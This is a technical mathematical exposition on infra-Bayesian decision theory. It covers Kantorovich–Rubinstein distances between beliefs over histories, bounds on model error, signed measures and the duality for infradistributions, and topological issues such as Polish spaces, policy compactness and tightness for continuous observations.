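1. At each finite history h of length N, leave the smaller of μ(h) and ν(h) in place. Some histories then have a surplus of μ and others a surplus of ν.
2. Go back one step. At each history of length N − 1, match as much surplus of μ as possible with surplus of ν among its extensions.
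3. Repeat this until the root.

The matched mass inside each cylinder set is then the smaller of its two probabilities. Over all histories of length n, these masses sum to 1 − TVₙ, so the plan's two histories agree for n steps with exactly this probability, for every n up to N. As N grows, some subsequence of these plans converges weak-*. Agreement for n steps is a clopen event, so it also has probability 1 − TVₙ under the limit plan, for every n.

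Working forwards from the root, as Völlering does, can separate shared mass too early, because the mass follows each measure's own conditional probabilities. Suppose the first observation is 1 with probability 0.8 under μ and 0.4 under ν, and after a 1 the next is 1 with probability 0.25 under μ and 0.5 under ν. Both measures give two 1s probability 0.2, so all of that mass could stay together, but the forward construction keeps only 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 together. The backward construction shows that the existence theorem is still correct.

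In *A geometric study of Wasserstein spaces*, Kloeckner (2013) proves a more general formula for all compact spaces in which any two balls are disjoint or nested, as they are here. His proof uses the fact that an optimal plan moves no more mass than necessary along any branch of the tree. *Wasserstein distance and metric trees* (2021) credits Evans and Matsen with a similar formula for finite trees with arbitrary branch lengths.

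We can also find a discounted utility function that attains the distance. Let the reward at each step be 1 if the history so far is more probable under μ than under ν, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward at step n − 1 is then higher under μ by exactly TVₙ, so the gap in expected discounted utility equals the right-hand side of the formula. Discounted utility has Lipschitz constant 1, so this proves duality on the history tree without the general theorem. D(μ, ν) is therefore the largest gap in expected discounted utility that rewards between 0 and 1 can produce.

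If two beliefs each put probability 1 on a single history, and the two histories agree on the first t steps and differ on the next, then TVₙ is 0 for n up to t and 1 afterwards. The formula then gives γᵗ, which is the distance between the histories, as expected. For example, if one belief puts probability 1 on the history whose only 1 is at step n, and the other puts probability 1 on the history with no 1s, the distance between them is γⁿ, although their total variation distance is 1.

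TVₙ never decreases as n grows, so the formula also implies

γⁿ⁻¹TVₙ ≤ D(μ, ν) ≤ (1 − γⁿ)TVₙ + γⁿ.

These bounds imply that a sequence of beliefs converges to μ in D exactly when its total variation distance from μ tends to 0 over every finite horizon. On finite alphabets, this means the probability of every cylinder set converges to its probability under μ, which is weak-* convergence. Schmitzer proves that D metrizes weak-* convergence of probability measures on every compact metric space.

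### Two coins

Suppose two beliefs agree about the actions, and the observations are independent flips of a coin with bias p under one belief and q under the other. We can produce each pair of flips from one random number between 0 and 1, so that they differ with probability |p − q|. The chance of a difference within n flips is then at most n|p − q|, so TVₙ is too. Since 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)², the formula gives

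D ≤ |p − q| / (1 − γ).

For biases of 0.50 and 0.51 and γ = 0.9, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance is at most 0.1, while the total variation distance over the whole future is 1.

The true distance is smaller still, because the evidence that separates two coins accumulates slowly. For biases (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2, *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) shows that the total variation distance over k flips is at most ε√(2k). In this symmetric case, we can even find D exactly. For an odd number of flips, TVₙ is the difference between the two coins' chances of a majority of 1s, and the next even number gives the same value. With 2m + 1 flips, the chance of a majority grows with the bias u at the rate (2m + 1)C(2m, m)(u(1 − u))ᵐ, where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m of 2m flips. Summing over m with the weights from the formula, and then integrating over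 u between the two biases, gives

D = ε / √(1 − γ² + γ²ε²).

With γ = 0.9, the distance is about 0.023 for 0.495 and 0.505, and nearly the same for 0.50 and 0.51. It is about 0.42 for 0.4 and 0.6, the limits of the running example.

If the biases change from flip to flip, we can't expect such a simple answer. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) notes that computing the total variation distance exactly is then #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. But efficient approximation algorithms exist, and dropping every term after the nth from our formula for D changes the result by at most γⁿ.

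### When a model is good enough

Let μ be the true distribution of histories under some policy and ν the distribution that a model predicts for the same policy. For any utility with Lipschitz constant L, the expected values under μ and ν differ by at most L · D(μ, ν). For discounted utility with rewards between 0 and 1, L is 1. If the model's predictions are exactly right for the first n steps, its estimate of the policy's value is therefore off by at most γⁿ, however wrong its later predictions are.

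*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses a cruder version of this bound, in which the difference in value up to a horizon is at most the total variation distance up to that horizon. Over an infinite horizon, its bound for the two coins is 1, the largest difference possible.

Most models are slightly wrong at every step rather than exactly right for a while. Suppose the model's prediction for the next observation is always within total variation distance δ of the truth, whatever the history. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study this problem for environments with states. The simulation lemma is a standard bound on the error in a policy's value, and the usual proof charges the model for a fresh error at every step. Lobel and Parr point out that these errors can add up to more than the entire probability.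 They track the overlap between the two distributions instead, which shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − δ per step. The same argument for histories gives TVₙ ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, and therefore

D ≤ δ / (1 − γ + γδ).

After normalisation and with exact rewards, Lobel and Parr's own bound has an extra factor of γ because their first reward depends on a state that the model is given.

Their example of a pair of environments that attains the bound translates into a lever that pays 1 at every step, while the model gives it a chance δ of breaking permanently at each step. The next table compares this lever with the symmetric coins, for a one-step error of 0.01:

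| γ | Simple bound, 0.01/(1 − γ) | Coins with biases 0.495 and 0.505 | Lever that may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.092 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.503 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.218 | 0.910 |

Beliefs about the coins stay close as long as ε is small compared with √(1 − γ), but beliefs about the lever stay close only if δ is small compared with 1 − γ. A patient agent therefore needs a much more accurate model of irreversible events than of repeated noise. Even for the coins, D gives the gap under the least favourable rewards. If the reward equals the observation, the gap is only 0.01 for every γ.

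An agent usually wants to choose a policy, not just evaluate one. Suppose the distance between truth and model is at most ε under every policy, and the agent follows the policy that is best in the model. The model overrates this policy by at most ε and underrates the truly best policy by at most ε, so the agent loses at most 2ε. Lobel and Parr give the same argument for their setting. Requiring the bound under every policy is demanding, because a model may predict the agent's past observations perfectly and still be badly wrong about policies that pull a lever the agent has never pulled.

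The worst-case values of two credal sets differ by at most ε if the Hausdorff distance between the sets is at most ε, meaning that each measure in either set is within ε of some measure in the other.

### Choosing γ

TVₙ doesn't depend on γ, so changing γ only changes the weights in the average. As with histories, every choice of γ gives the same topology. Theorems that use only the topology on beliefs therefore don't depend on the agent's patience.

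The distance D depends on γ. As γ approaches 0, D tends to the disagreement about the first step. As γ approaches 1, D tends to the total variation distance over the whole future, which is 1 for any two coins with different biases. D's advantage over total variation therefore holds only for a fixed degree of patience γ.

For the bound on expected utility, the base β of the history distance should be at least the agent's discount factor γ. If β is smaller, discounted utility is only Hölder continuous, and by Jensen's inequality the bound weakens to D^(ln γ / ln β).

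A larger base also makes the space of beliefs harder to approximate with a finite list. By Kloeckner's estimate, covering it with balls of radius r takes, very roughly, at least exp(r⁻ˢ) balls, where s is the Hausdorff dimension of the space of histories. With four action–observation pairs, s is ln 4 / ln(1/γ), which is about 13 for γ = 0.9 and 138 for γ = 0.99. The space of beliefs is compact for both values of γ, but that alone doesn't make it small enough to search.

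### Restricting to bounded functions

Infra-Bayesian definitions of the distance often also require f to lie between −1 and 1. This doesn't change the distance between probability measures on infinite histories. No two histories are more than 1 apart, so the values of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 span at most 1. We can therefore subtract a constant from f to bring its values between −1 and 1, which doesn't change ∫ f dμ − ∫ f dν because both measures have total mass 1.

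The bound on f is necessary when total masses differ, as they can for a-measures. Adding a constant c to f then changes the gap by c times the difference in mass, so without the bound the distance would be infinite. With it, the distance between a probability measure and half of that measure is 1/2. Transport can also handle unequal masses if some mass can stay unmatched for a penalty, and *Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance and barycenter for finitely supported measures* (2021) derives a closed formula for such a distance on trees whose leaves are all equally far from the root.

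The two definitions also differ for probability measures on unbounded spaces. On the real line, let the nth belief put probability 1 − 1/n on the point 0 and 1/n on the point n. These beliefs converge weak-* to certainty of 0, but their transport distance from that limit is always 1, because a mass of 1/n has to move a distance of n. The distance defined with bounded functions is at most 2/n, so it tends to 0. The bounded version metrizes weak-* convergence in this setting, but neither version does so for signed measures.

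## Signed measures and the dual description of a set of beliefs

The difference μ − ν between two beliefs is a signed measure. It gives positive mass to events more probable under μ and negative mass to events more probable under ν. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance depends only on this difference, so it extends to a norm on all finite signed measures. For beliefs on a compact space, convergence in this distance is equivalent to weak-* convergence, but this equivalence fails for signed measures in general. Appel and Kosoy encountered this problem because they originally defined an infradistribution as a set of pairs of a signed measure and a number.

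### The Jordan decomposition and the total variation norm

Let m be a finite signed measure on a compact metric space X. By the Hahn decomposition theorem, we can split X into two events P and N such that m is nonnegative on every event contained in P and nonpositive on every event contained in N. For every event A, let m⁺(A) = m(A ∩ P) and m⁻(A) = −m(A ∩ N). Both are finite measures, and m = m⁺ − m⁻. This is called the Jordan decomposition of m. It involves no unnecessary cancellation, because if m = α − β for some other measures α and β, then α is at least m⁺ and β is at least m⁻ on every event.

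For example, let μ and ν describe one flip of a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. Then m⁺ is a mass of 0.2 on the outcome 1, and m⁻ is a mass of 0.2 on the outcome 0. To turn μ into ν, we move the surplus m⁺ from 1 to 0, where it fills the deficit m⁻.

The total variation norm ‖m‖ is m⁺(X) + m⁻(X). For a difference of two probability measures, it is twice their total variation distance. If ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖ becomes arbitrarily small as i and j grow, the masses of all events converge uniformly, and the limit is again a finite signed measure. The finite signed measures therefore form a Banach space, a normed vector space in which every such sequence has a limit. However, Angrisani, Ascione and Manzo (2021) point out in *Atomic decomposition of finite signed measures on compacts of Rn* that the norm does not depend on distances in X.

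### Where the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm fails

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm of m is the largest value of |∫ f dm| over functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and values between −1 and 1. Angrisani and colleagues define the same norm through transport, with a penalty of 1 for each unit of mass left unmatched. The point mass δ(x) at x therefore has norm 1, and the norm of δ(x) − δ(y) is the distance between x and y, capped at 2.

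Let h be the history in which every action and observation is 0, and let hₙ differ from h only by a 1 observed at step n, so that hₙ is at distance γⁿ from h. Consider the signed measures

mₙ = γ^(−n/2) (δ(hₙ) − δ(h)).

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm of mₙ is γ^(−n/2) · γⁿ = γ^(n/2), which tends to 0. But the mₙ do not converge to 0 in the weak-* sense. Let f(g) be the square root of the distance from g to h. This function is continuous, with f(h) = 0 and f(hₙ) = γ^(n/2), so ∫ f dmₙ = 1 for every n. For γ = 0.81 and n = 20, the two masses are about 8.2 and −8.2, and the norm is about 0.12.

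The function f is also a discounted utility for a more patient agent. If the reward is 0 until a history departs from h and 1 from then on, the normalised utility with discount factor √γ is f. For γ = 0.81, that discount factor is 0.9.

The example works because f is continuous but not Lipschitz. A linear functional on signed measures is continuous in the weak-* topology when it is given by integrating a fixed continuous function. Angrisani and colleagues report that the linear functionals continuous in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm correspond only to Lipschitz functions.

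The norm is also incomplete. The difference δ(hₙ) − δ(h) has norm γⁿ, so the partial sums of these differences over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on get arbitrarily close to one another. Each term with n < k subtracts a mass of 1 from the cylinder set of histories that begin with k steps of zeros, because the set contains h but not hₙ. Later terms leave its mass unchanged. A limit would therefore have to give this set mass −(k − 1) for every k, which no finite signed measure can do because its masses are bounded. For compact domains in Euclidean space, Angrisani and colleagues prove that the missing limits of signed measures with total mass 0 are all infinite weighted sums of differences between point masses.

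No metric gives the weak-* topology on the space of all finite signed measures when X is infinite. Each basic weak-* neighbourhood of 0 bounds the integrals of only finitely many continuous functions. If a metric gave this topology, a countable list of functions would be enough to define a base of neighbourhoods of 0, and every continuous function would be a finite linear combination of functions on that list. This is impossible because C(X) has uncountable dimension.

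On a set of signed measures where ‖m‖ is bounded, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm does give the weak-* topology. In the counterexample, ‖mₙ‖ = 2γ^(−n/2) grows without bound. This can't happen for a convergent sequence of non-negative measures, because their total mass is the integral of the constant function 1, which must also converge.

### Measures with a number attached

An a-measure is a pair (m, b) of a finite measure m and a number b ≥ 0. Its score for a utility function f is ∫ f dm + b. The number b stands for utility already secured, for instance on histories that the agent's observations have since ruled out. For a set B of such pairs, the expectation of f is the worst score,

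E_B(f) = inf { ∫ f dm + b : (m, b) in B }.

A credal set is the case in which every m is a probability measure and every b is 0.

Many different sets give the same expectations. Appel and Kosoy wanted to treat such sets as a single hypothesis, so they enlarged each one as far as possible without lowering the expectation of any continuous utility with values between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, x and y, and B contains only the pair ((0.5, 0.5), 0), which represents a fair coin with no guaranteed utility. Its score is 0.5f(x) + 0.5f(y). Adding ((−0.2, 0), 0.2) to this pair gives ((0.3, 0.5), 0.2), whose score is higher by 0.2(1 − f(x)). Since f(x) is at most 1, the new pair never scores lower than the old one, so including it in B changes no expectation. The new pair in effect replaces a 0.2 chance of x with a sure utility of 0.2. Both pairs are a-measures, but their difference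 is not, because it has mass −0.2 at x.

The added pair (m, b) is an sa-measure, meaning that m is a finite signed measure and b is a number at least as large as the negative mass of m, so b ≥ m⁻(X). (Many infra-Bayesian texts treat m⁻ as a negative measure and write the condition as b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0.) An sa-measure never has a negative score, because the integral of a function between 0 and 1 with respect to m is at least −m⁻(X). Conversely, every pair whose score is never negative is an sa-measure, because some continuous functions come arbitrarily close to being 1 on N and 0 on P.

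The upper completion of B is the set of all sums of a member of B and an sa-measure. For the fair coin, it consists of the pairs ((p, q), b) with

b ≥ max(0.5 − p, 0) + max(0.5 − q, 0).

The upper completion includes ((0, 0), 1), which is a guaranteed utility of 1, and pairs with negative mass such as ((−1, 0.5), 1.5). Appel and Kosoy prove that the upper completion of a closed convex set contains every pair that we could add to the set without lowering any expectation.

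A minimal point of B is a member that is not the sum of another member and a nonzero sa-measure. The fair coin is the only minimal point of its upper completion. Every member M of a closed set B is the sum of a minimal point and an sa-measure, so the minimal points determine all expectations. Appel and Kosoy prove this with Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, but we can avoid it. The members of B that we can turn into M by adding an sa-measure have bounded b and bounded mass. They therefore form a weak-* compact set, and one of them has the lowest score for the constant utility 1/2. Every nonzero sa-measure has a positive score for this utility, so that member is minimal.

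### Legendre–Fenchel duality

In the original theory, an infradistribution is a nonempty, closed, convex and upper complete set H of sa-measures whose minimal points are all a-measures. The functional h(f) = E_H(f) must also be uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. For compact X, the duality theorem states that these sets correspond one to one to the concave, monotone, uniformly continuous functionals h with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, defined on continuous functions from X to the interval from 0 to 1. To recover the set from the functional, we take

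H = { (m, b) : ∫ f dm + b ≥ h(f) for every f }.

For a given m, the smallest permitted b is the supremum of h(f) − ∫ f dm over all f. Up to signs, this is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of h. We can picture the score of each pair (m, b) as a plane over the space of utility functions. H contains the pairs whose planes never pass below the graph of h, and h is the lower envelope of these planes.

In the running example, let f depend only on the first observation. The chance of a 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so

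h(f) = (f(0) + f(1))/2 − 0.1 |f(1) − f(0)|.

**Concavity** follows from taking an infimum. Each pair's score for a mixture of f and g is the same mixture of its scores for f and g, so the worst score for the mixture is at least the mixture of the worst scores. This is why tossing a coin helped with the bets on urn II. Concavity holds even if H isn't convex, but we need H to be convex and closed so that each h corresponds to only one set.

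**Monotonicity** means that h(f) ≤ h(g) whenever f ≤ g everywhere. It holds if the minimal points are a-measures, because replacing f with g cannot lower the integral under a non-negative measure. Conversely, suppose h is monotone and (m, b) belongs to H. Raising f to 1 on the negative set N of m cannot lower h(f), and the score of the raised function is ∫ f dm⁺ + b − m⁻(X). By approximating the raised function with continuous functions, we find that (m⁺, b − m⁻(X)) also belongs to H. So if m has any negative mass, (m, b) is not minimal.

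Upper completeness restricts the theory to utilities between 0 and 1. If f(x) > 1 at some point x, adding a large enough multiple of (−δ(x), 1) to a member of H makes its score as negative as we like, so the expectation of f is −∞.

The **continuity** of h is related to the masses of the minimal points. If no mass exceeds λ, then h has Lipschitz constant at most λ. Uniform continuity is a weaker condition and allows unbounded masses. For example, on a space with a single point, a utility function is just a number u, and h(u) = √u meets every condition of the theorem. Its minimal points are the pairs (λ, 1/(4λ)) with λ ≥ 1/2, which correspond to the tangents of the curve, so their masses are unbounded. At u = 0 the infimum of the scores is 0, but no pair attains it. Appel and Kosoy describe the bound on mass as convenient rather than essential. The weaker condition has the advantage that uniform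 limits preserve it. They do not always preserve Lipschitz continuity, since the functionals min(ku, √u) have Lipschitz constant k and are within 1/(4k) of √u, which is not Lipschitz.

**Normalisation** requires that E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 are the worst and best constant utilities. If a set meets all the other conditions, we can normalise it by replacing each pair (m, b) with (m, b − E(0)) / (E(1) − E(0)). This fails only when E(0) = E(1), in which case every utility function has the same expectation and no choice the agent makes can improve its worst case.

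The set recovered from h contains H by construction. We use the Hahn–Banach separation theorem to prove that it contains nothing else. If a pair M lies outside the closed convex set H, some continuous linear functional φ has a lower value at M than its infimum over H. In the weak-* topology, φ has the form φ(m, b) = ∫ g dm + cb for some continuous function g and number c. If φ were negative at some sa-measure, adding large multiples of that sa-measure to a member of H would make φ arbitrarily negative on H, which is impossible. So φ is non-negative at (δ(x), 0) and at (−δ(x), 1), which gives 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ c for every x. Also, c is positive, because otherwise φ would be zero everywhere. Dividing by c gives a utility function f = g/c with values between 0 and 1 for which M scores less than h(f), so M is not in the recovered set.

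Any two different infradistributions disagree about the value of some continuous utility. The topology matters because it determines which functionals can separate a point from a set. In total variation, the indicator function of the event "the long-run frequency of 1s is 0.5" defines a continuous functional that separates that hypothesis from every belief outside it, but no continuous utility does this.

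Compactness of X is also necessary. Suppose the first observation can be any whole number, and let h(f) be the limit inferior of f(n) as n grows. This h is concave, monotone, normalised and 1-Lipschitz, but no set of a-measures produces it. Let fₖ be 0 up to the number k and 1 beyond it, so that h(fₖ) = 1 for every k. For any finite measure m, ∫ fₖ dm tends to 0 as k grows, so any pair (m, b) whose score is at least h(f) for every f must have b ≥ 1. The worst score of the zero function would then be at least 1, but h(0) = 0.

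### The revisions

Appel and Kosoy first used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric to define the topology on these pairs, and later replaced it with weak-* convergence. The change did not affect which sets are infradistributions. If H is convex, upper complete and closed in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm, the separation argument gives a Lipschitz utility that separates each excluded pair from H. The score of a Lipschitz utility is also weak-* continuous, so H is weak-* closed. Conversely, suppose H is convex, upper complete and weak-* closed. Every continuous utility is a uniform limit of Lipschitz ones, and h is uniformly continuous, so the inequalities for Lipschitz utilities are enough to define H. Each of these inequalities defines a norm-closed set, so H is norm-closed. The correction was still necessary, because statements about the convergence of signed measures with unbounded mass are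 false under the old definition.

A later revision removed signed measures from the definition of an infradistribution. In it, Appel and Kosoy extended expectations to all bounded continuous functions, including those with values below 0 or above 1. The set corresponding to a monotone functional then can't contain a pair whose measure m has negative mass anywhere. If it did, there would be a continuous g ≥ 0 with ∫ g dm < 0. The pair's score for cg would fall without limit as c grows, but monotonicity requires h(cg) ≥ h(0) = 0. The original theory avoids this contradiction only because its utilities are at most 1.

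With the new definition, the only pairs that never have a negative score are those of the form (0, b) with b ≥ 0, so the upper completion only raises b. To find a minimal point, we lower b as far as we can without leaving the set. In the two-outcome case, the upper completion of the fair coin no longer contains the pair ((0.3, 0.5), 0.2), because when f(x) = 2 and f(y) = 0 the pair scores 0.8 and the fair coin scores 1.

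Several natural kinds of infradistribution have simple descriptions on both sides of this later duality, for every a ≥ 0 and every constant c:

| What all minimal points (m, b) satisfy | Equivalent property of h |
|---|---|
| b = 0 | h(af) = a h(f) |
| m has total mass 1 | h(f + c) = h(f) + c |
| b = 0 and m has total mass 1 | h(af + c) = a h(f) + c |
| b plus the total mass of m is 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) |

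The third row describes credal sets. A pair of the kind in the last row can represent a probability b that the agent receives utility 1 outright and a probability 1 − b that the interaction goes ahead.

Even in the original theory, every minimal point is an a-measure, so negative mass was never part of what the agent believes. The signed measures record which other pairs can't be worse, given that no utility exceeds 1. That bound is a real assumption about the agent, and the revised definition gives up some of the bound's benefits. When 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible utilities, h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 is a natural normalisation. If utilities can take any bounded range of values, the constant 1 has no special role. Appel and Kosoy kept the old normalisation but conceded that it had become more arbitrary.

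## Continuous observations: Polish spaces, tightness and Prokhorov's theorem

We usually model a thermometer reading as a real number and an image as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1. Actual sensors have finite resolution, so the finite theory already covers them. But in that theory, readings of 20.00 and 20.01 degrees are as different as readings of 20 and 90, and every increase in resolution produces a larger space of histories. Real-valued observations avoid both problems, but several earlier arguments no longer work.

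### Polish spaces

A Polish space is a topological space that has a countable dense subset and whose topology comes from some complete metric. A subset is dense if every point of the space has members of the subset arbitrarily close to it. Because the dense subset is countable, a finite description can specify any observation to any desired accuracy. A metric is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point of the space.

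Finite sets, the whole numbers and the real line are Polish, and so is the space of images with a fixed number of pixels. If we model a sound as a continuous function of time on a bounded interval, sounds also form a Polish space, because polynomials with rational coefficients come arbitrarily close to any of them. The probability measures on a Polish space form another Polish space under weak-* convergence.

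The complete metric need not be the usual one. *Session 1 notes (tightness)* gives the example of the open interval from 0 to 1. The interval isn't complete in the usual metric, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to 0, which isn't in the interval. But we can stretch the interval over the whole real line without changing which sets are open, and the line's usual metric is complete.

The rational numbers with their usual topology aren't Polish, because no complete metric induces that topology. By Baire's theorem, a nonempty complete metric space without isolated points is uncountable, and the rationals are countable. The space of bounded real sequences, with the supremum of the absolute differences between corresponding terms as the distance, is complete but not separable, so it isn't Polish either. It contains uncountably many sequences of 0s and 1s, any two of them at distance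 1, so no countable subset can be dense.

A countable product of Polish spaces is Polish, so infinite histories of real-valued observations form a Polish space. Let d be a complete metric on action–observation pairs. For two histories with pairs x₀, x₁, … and y₀, y₁, …, we can use the distance

(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ min(1, d(xₜ, yₜ)).

If a sequence of histories is Cauchy in this metric, its pairs at each step also form a Cauchy sequence, so it converges step by step. The histories whose first n pairs come from a countable dense set of pairs and whose later pairs all equal one fixed pair, for some n, form a countable dense subset.

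If the reward depends only on the latest pair, lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1, then discounted utility also has Lipschitz constant 1 in this metric. Discounting was enough to make utility continuous with finite alphabets, but here the reward must be continuous too. For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is at least 20 degrees and 0 otherwise. The point mass at 20 − 1/n converges weakly to the point mass at 20, but the expected reward is 0 for every n and 1 in the limit.

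### One measurable structure, many topologies

A standard Borel space is a measurable space whose measurable sets are the Borel sets of some Polish topology. The rational numbers are standard Borel even though their usual topology isn't Polish, because the discrete topology is Polish and has the same Borel sets. The observation spaces in Sparre Andersen and Jessen's counterexample are not standard Borel.

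Kazimierz Kuratowski proved that any two uncountable standard Borel spaces are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one correspondence between them is measurable in both directions. For assigning probabilities, the spaces of real numbers, images and infinite sequences of coin flips therefore have the same measurable structure. The extension theorems for random processes use only this structure.

We can change the topology of a space without changing its Borel sets. Let temperatures range from 0 to 40 degrees, and treat the readings below 20 and the readings of 20 or more as two separate pieces, each with its usual topology. The result is a Polish space with the same events and the same probability measures. The threshold reward is now continuous, but the sequence 20 − 1/n no longer has a convergent subsequence, so the space is no longer compact. In general, we can make any Borel set in a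 Polish space clopen by adding open sets to the topology, while keeping the space Polish and its Borel sets the same.

The choice of topology is therefore part of the model. The usual topology suits an agent that can read temperatures to any finite precision but never exactly. Such an agent can verify "below 20" whenever it is true, but at exactly 20 degrees it might never verify "at least 20". The split topology suits an agent with a thermostat that reports which side of the threshold the temperature is on. Splitting the space only to make a reward continuous gives up compactness and assumes a sensor that the agent may not have.

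### What no longer holds

Different observation spaces break different parts of the finite theory. With finitely many actions, the main cases are:

| Possible observations | Infinite histories are compact | Fixing an exact finite history gives an open set | Deterministic policies form a compact metrizable space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite set | yes | yes | yes |
| The whole numbers | no | yes | yes |
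| The interval from 0 to 1 | yes | no | no |
| The real line | no | no | no |

Compactness depends on whether observations can escape to infinity, not on whether they are continuous. Images with brightness values between 0 and 1 form a compact space, so infinite histories of images do too, by Tychonoff's theorem. Kosoy keeps compactness for imprecise bandits by taking outcomes from a compact convex set and letting the actions form any compact Polish space.

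The set of histories whose first reading is exactly 20 degrees is closed but not open, because every such history has neighbours with slightly different readings. If observations range over the interval from 0 to 1, a clopen set of histories can restrict only the agent's actions. In Schulte and Juhl's terms, the agent then cannot decide any nontrivial hypothesis about its observations with certainty.

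We therefore can't test weak-* convergence on the probabilities of exact finite histories. The portmanteau theorem lets us test it instead on boxes such as "the first reading lies between 19.9 and 20.1", as long as the limiting belief gives the edges of the box probability 0. Exact readings often have probability 0, which also complicates conditioning.

### Policies over uncountably many histories

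With finite alphabets, the space of policies is a compact product of countably many factors, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this to prove that optimal policies exist.

With real-valued observations, there are uncountably many finite histories. The product space of policies is still compact, but no metric gives its topology, and sequences of policies may have no convergent subsequence. Suppose the agent first observes a number x between 0 and 1 and then chooses action 0 or 1. Let the nth policy choose the nth binary digit of x. For any subsequence, some x has digits that alternate along it, so the actions chosen after observing x don't converge.

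Most members of the product also aren't measurable, so they have no expected utility. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) therefore distinguishes the space of all policies from the space of measurable policies, and defines Bayesian regret for the measurable ones.

The digit policies do converge in another sense. If x is uniformly distributed, then for any integrable payoff g(x, a), the expected payoff of the nth policy tends to the expected average of g(x, 0) and g(x, 1), which is the expected payoff of choosing a by a fair coin toss. No deterministic policy has this expected payoff for every g, so a compact space must include stochastic policies.

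We can define this kind of convergence relative to a reference measure on what the agent sees. Two stochastic policies count as the same if they differ only on a set of measure 0. Policies converge if the expectation of g(x, a) converges for every function g that is measurable in x, bounded and continuous in a, and whose largest absolute value over a is integrable in x. *Optimal Control of Partially Observable Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2017) gives this condition with time in place of x. *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games* (2025) calls these classes of policies Young measures and reports that they form a compact metric space.

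Requiring a reference measure significantly restricts infra-Bayesian agents, because any event with probability 0 under the reference measure must also have probability 0 under every belief the agent considers. For example, if a credal set contains the point mass at x for every x between 0 and 1, no reference measure works, because it would have to give positive mass to uncountably many points.

This problem does not arise for a single environment. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) represents each policy by the probability measure it produces on infinite histories, called a strategic measure. The paper uses results by Manfred Schäl, Nowak and Erik Balder to show that these measures form a compact set in the weak-* topology. One sufficient condition is that the available actions form a compact set and the probability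 of each event at the next step varies continuously with the action. This condition always holds when there are finitely many actions, and we can take the entire finite history as the state, so the result covers every measurable environment with finitely many actions.

In this case, the topology of the observations has no effect. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) defines Schäl's original topology on strategic measures using test functions that are continuous in the actions but only measurable in the states. Nowak showed that this topology coincides with the weak-* topology on the set of strategic measures. So if the environment is known and there are finitely many actions, an optimal policy exists even for the threshold reward at 20 degrees. Some deterministic policy is also optimal, because a stochastic policy's expected utility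 is an average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies.

The agent's memory matters more. Suppose the agent observes x and acts twice, and the nth policy chooses the nth binary digit of x both times. In the limit, the agent tosses one coin and repeats the result. Only an agent that remembers its first action can do this, so the strategic measures of forgetful agents need not form a closed set. The closedness argument in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) also relies on perfect recall.

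If the environment has states and the adversary chooses afresh at each one, we can optimise one step at a time and don't need a compact space of policies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) takes this approach. Discounting makes the worst-case Bellman operator a contraction, so Banach's fixed-point theorem gives a unique bounded continuous value function. By Berge's maximum theorem, the best choices at each state form a nonempty set that varies semicontinuously with the state. A measurable selection theorem then gives a measurable policy that makes one of these choices at each state. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) obtains a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the current state, assuming the adversary's sets of distributions are weakly compact.

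Without continuity, some authors enlarge the class of policies to universally measurable ones, which are measurable under every probability measure once we add that measure's null sets to the Borel sets. In this larger class, a single policy can be nearly optimal from every starting state. *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (2022) notes that, for each finite measure, a universally measurable function equals some Borel function almost everywhere.

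### Tightness

A family of probability measures is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set has measure at least 1 − ε under all of them. Consider the family of beliefs in which the nth belief assigns probability 1 to the first observation being the whole number n. This family is not tight, because a compact set of whole numbers is finite and so has probability 0 under all but finitely many of these beliefs.

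If a real random variable has mean between −1 and 1 and variance at most 1, its expected square is at most 2, because the expected square is the variance plus the square of the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the variable is at least R away from 0 with probability at most 2/R². For R = 14.2 this bound is just under 1%, so the interval from −14.2 to 14.2 has probability at least 99% under every distribution that meets these conditions.

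This family isn't convex, because averaging two distributions with means −1 and 1 and variance 1 gives a distribution with variance 2. But averaging preserves bounds on the mean and on the expected square. The distributions with mean between −1 and 1 and expected square at most 2 form a credal set, and the same interval works for all of them.

For an infinite sequence of such observations, we divide the total error ε among the steps, allowing the kth observation to leave its interval with probability at most ε/2ᵏ. The interval must then extend to √(2ᵏ⁺¹/ε) on each side of 0. For ε = 0.01, this is 20 for the first observation, about 28 for the second and about 453 for the tenth. The product of these intervals is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and the total probability of leaving it is at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε. The observations need not be independent. The intervals have to grow because,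 for example, independent normally distributed observations will eventually leave any fixed interval with probability 1.

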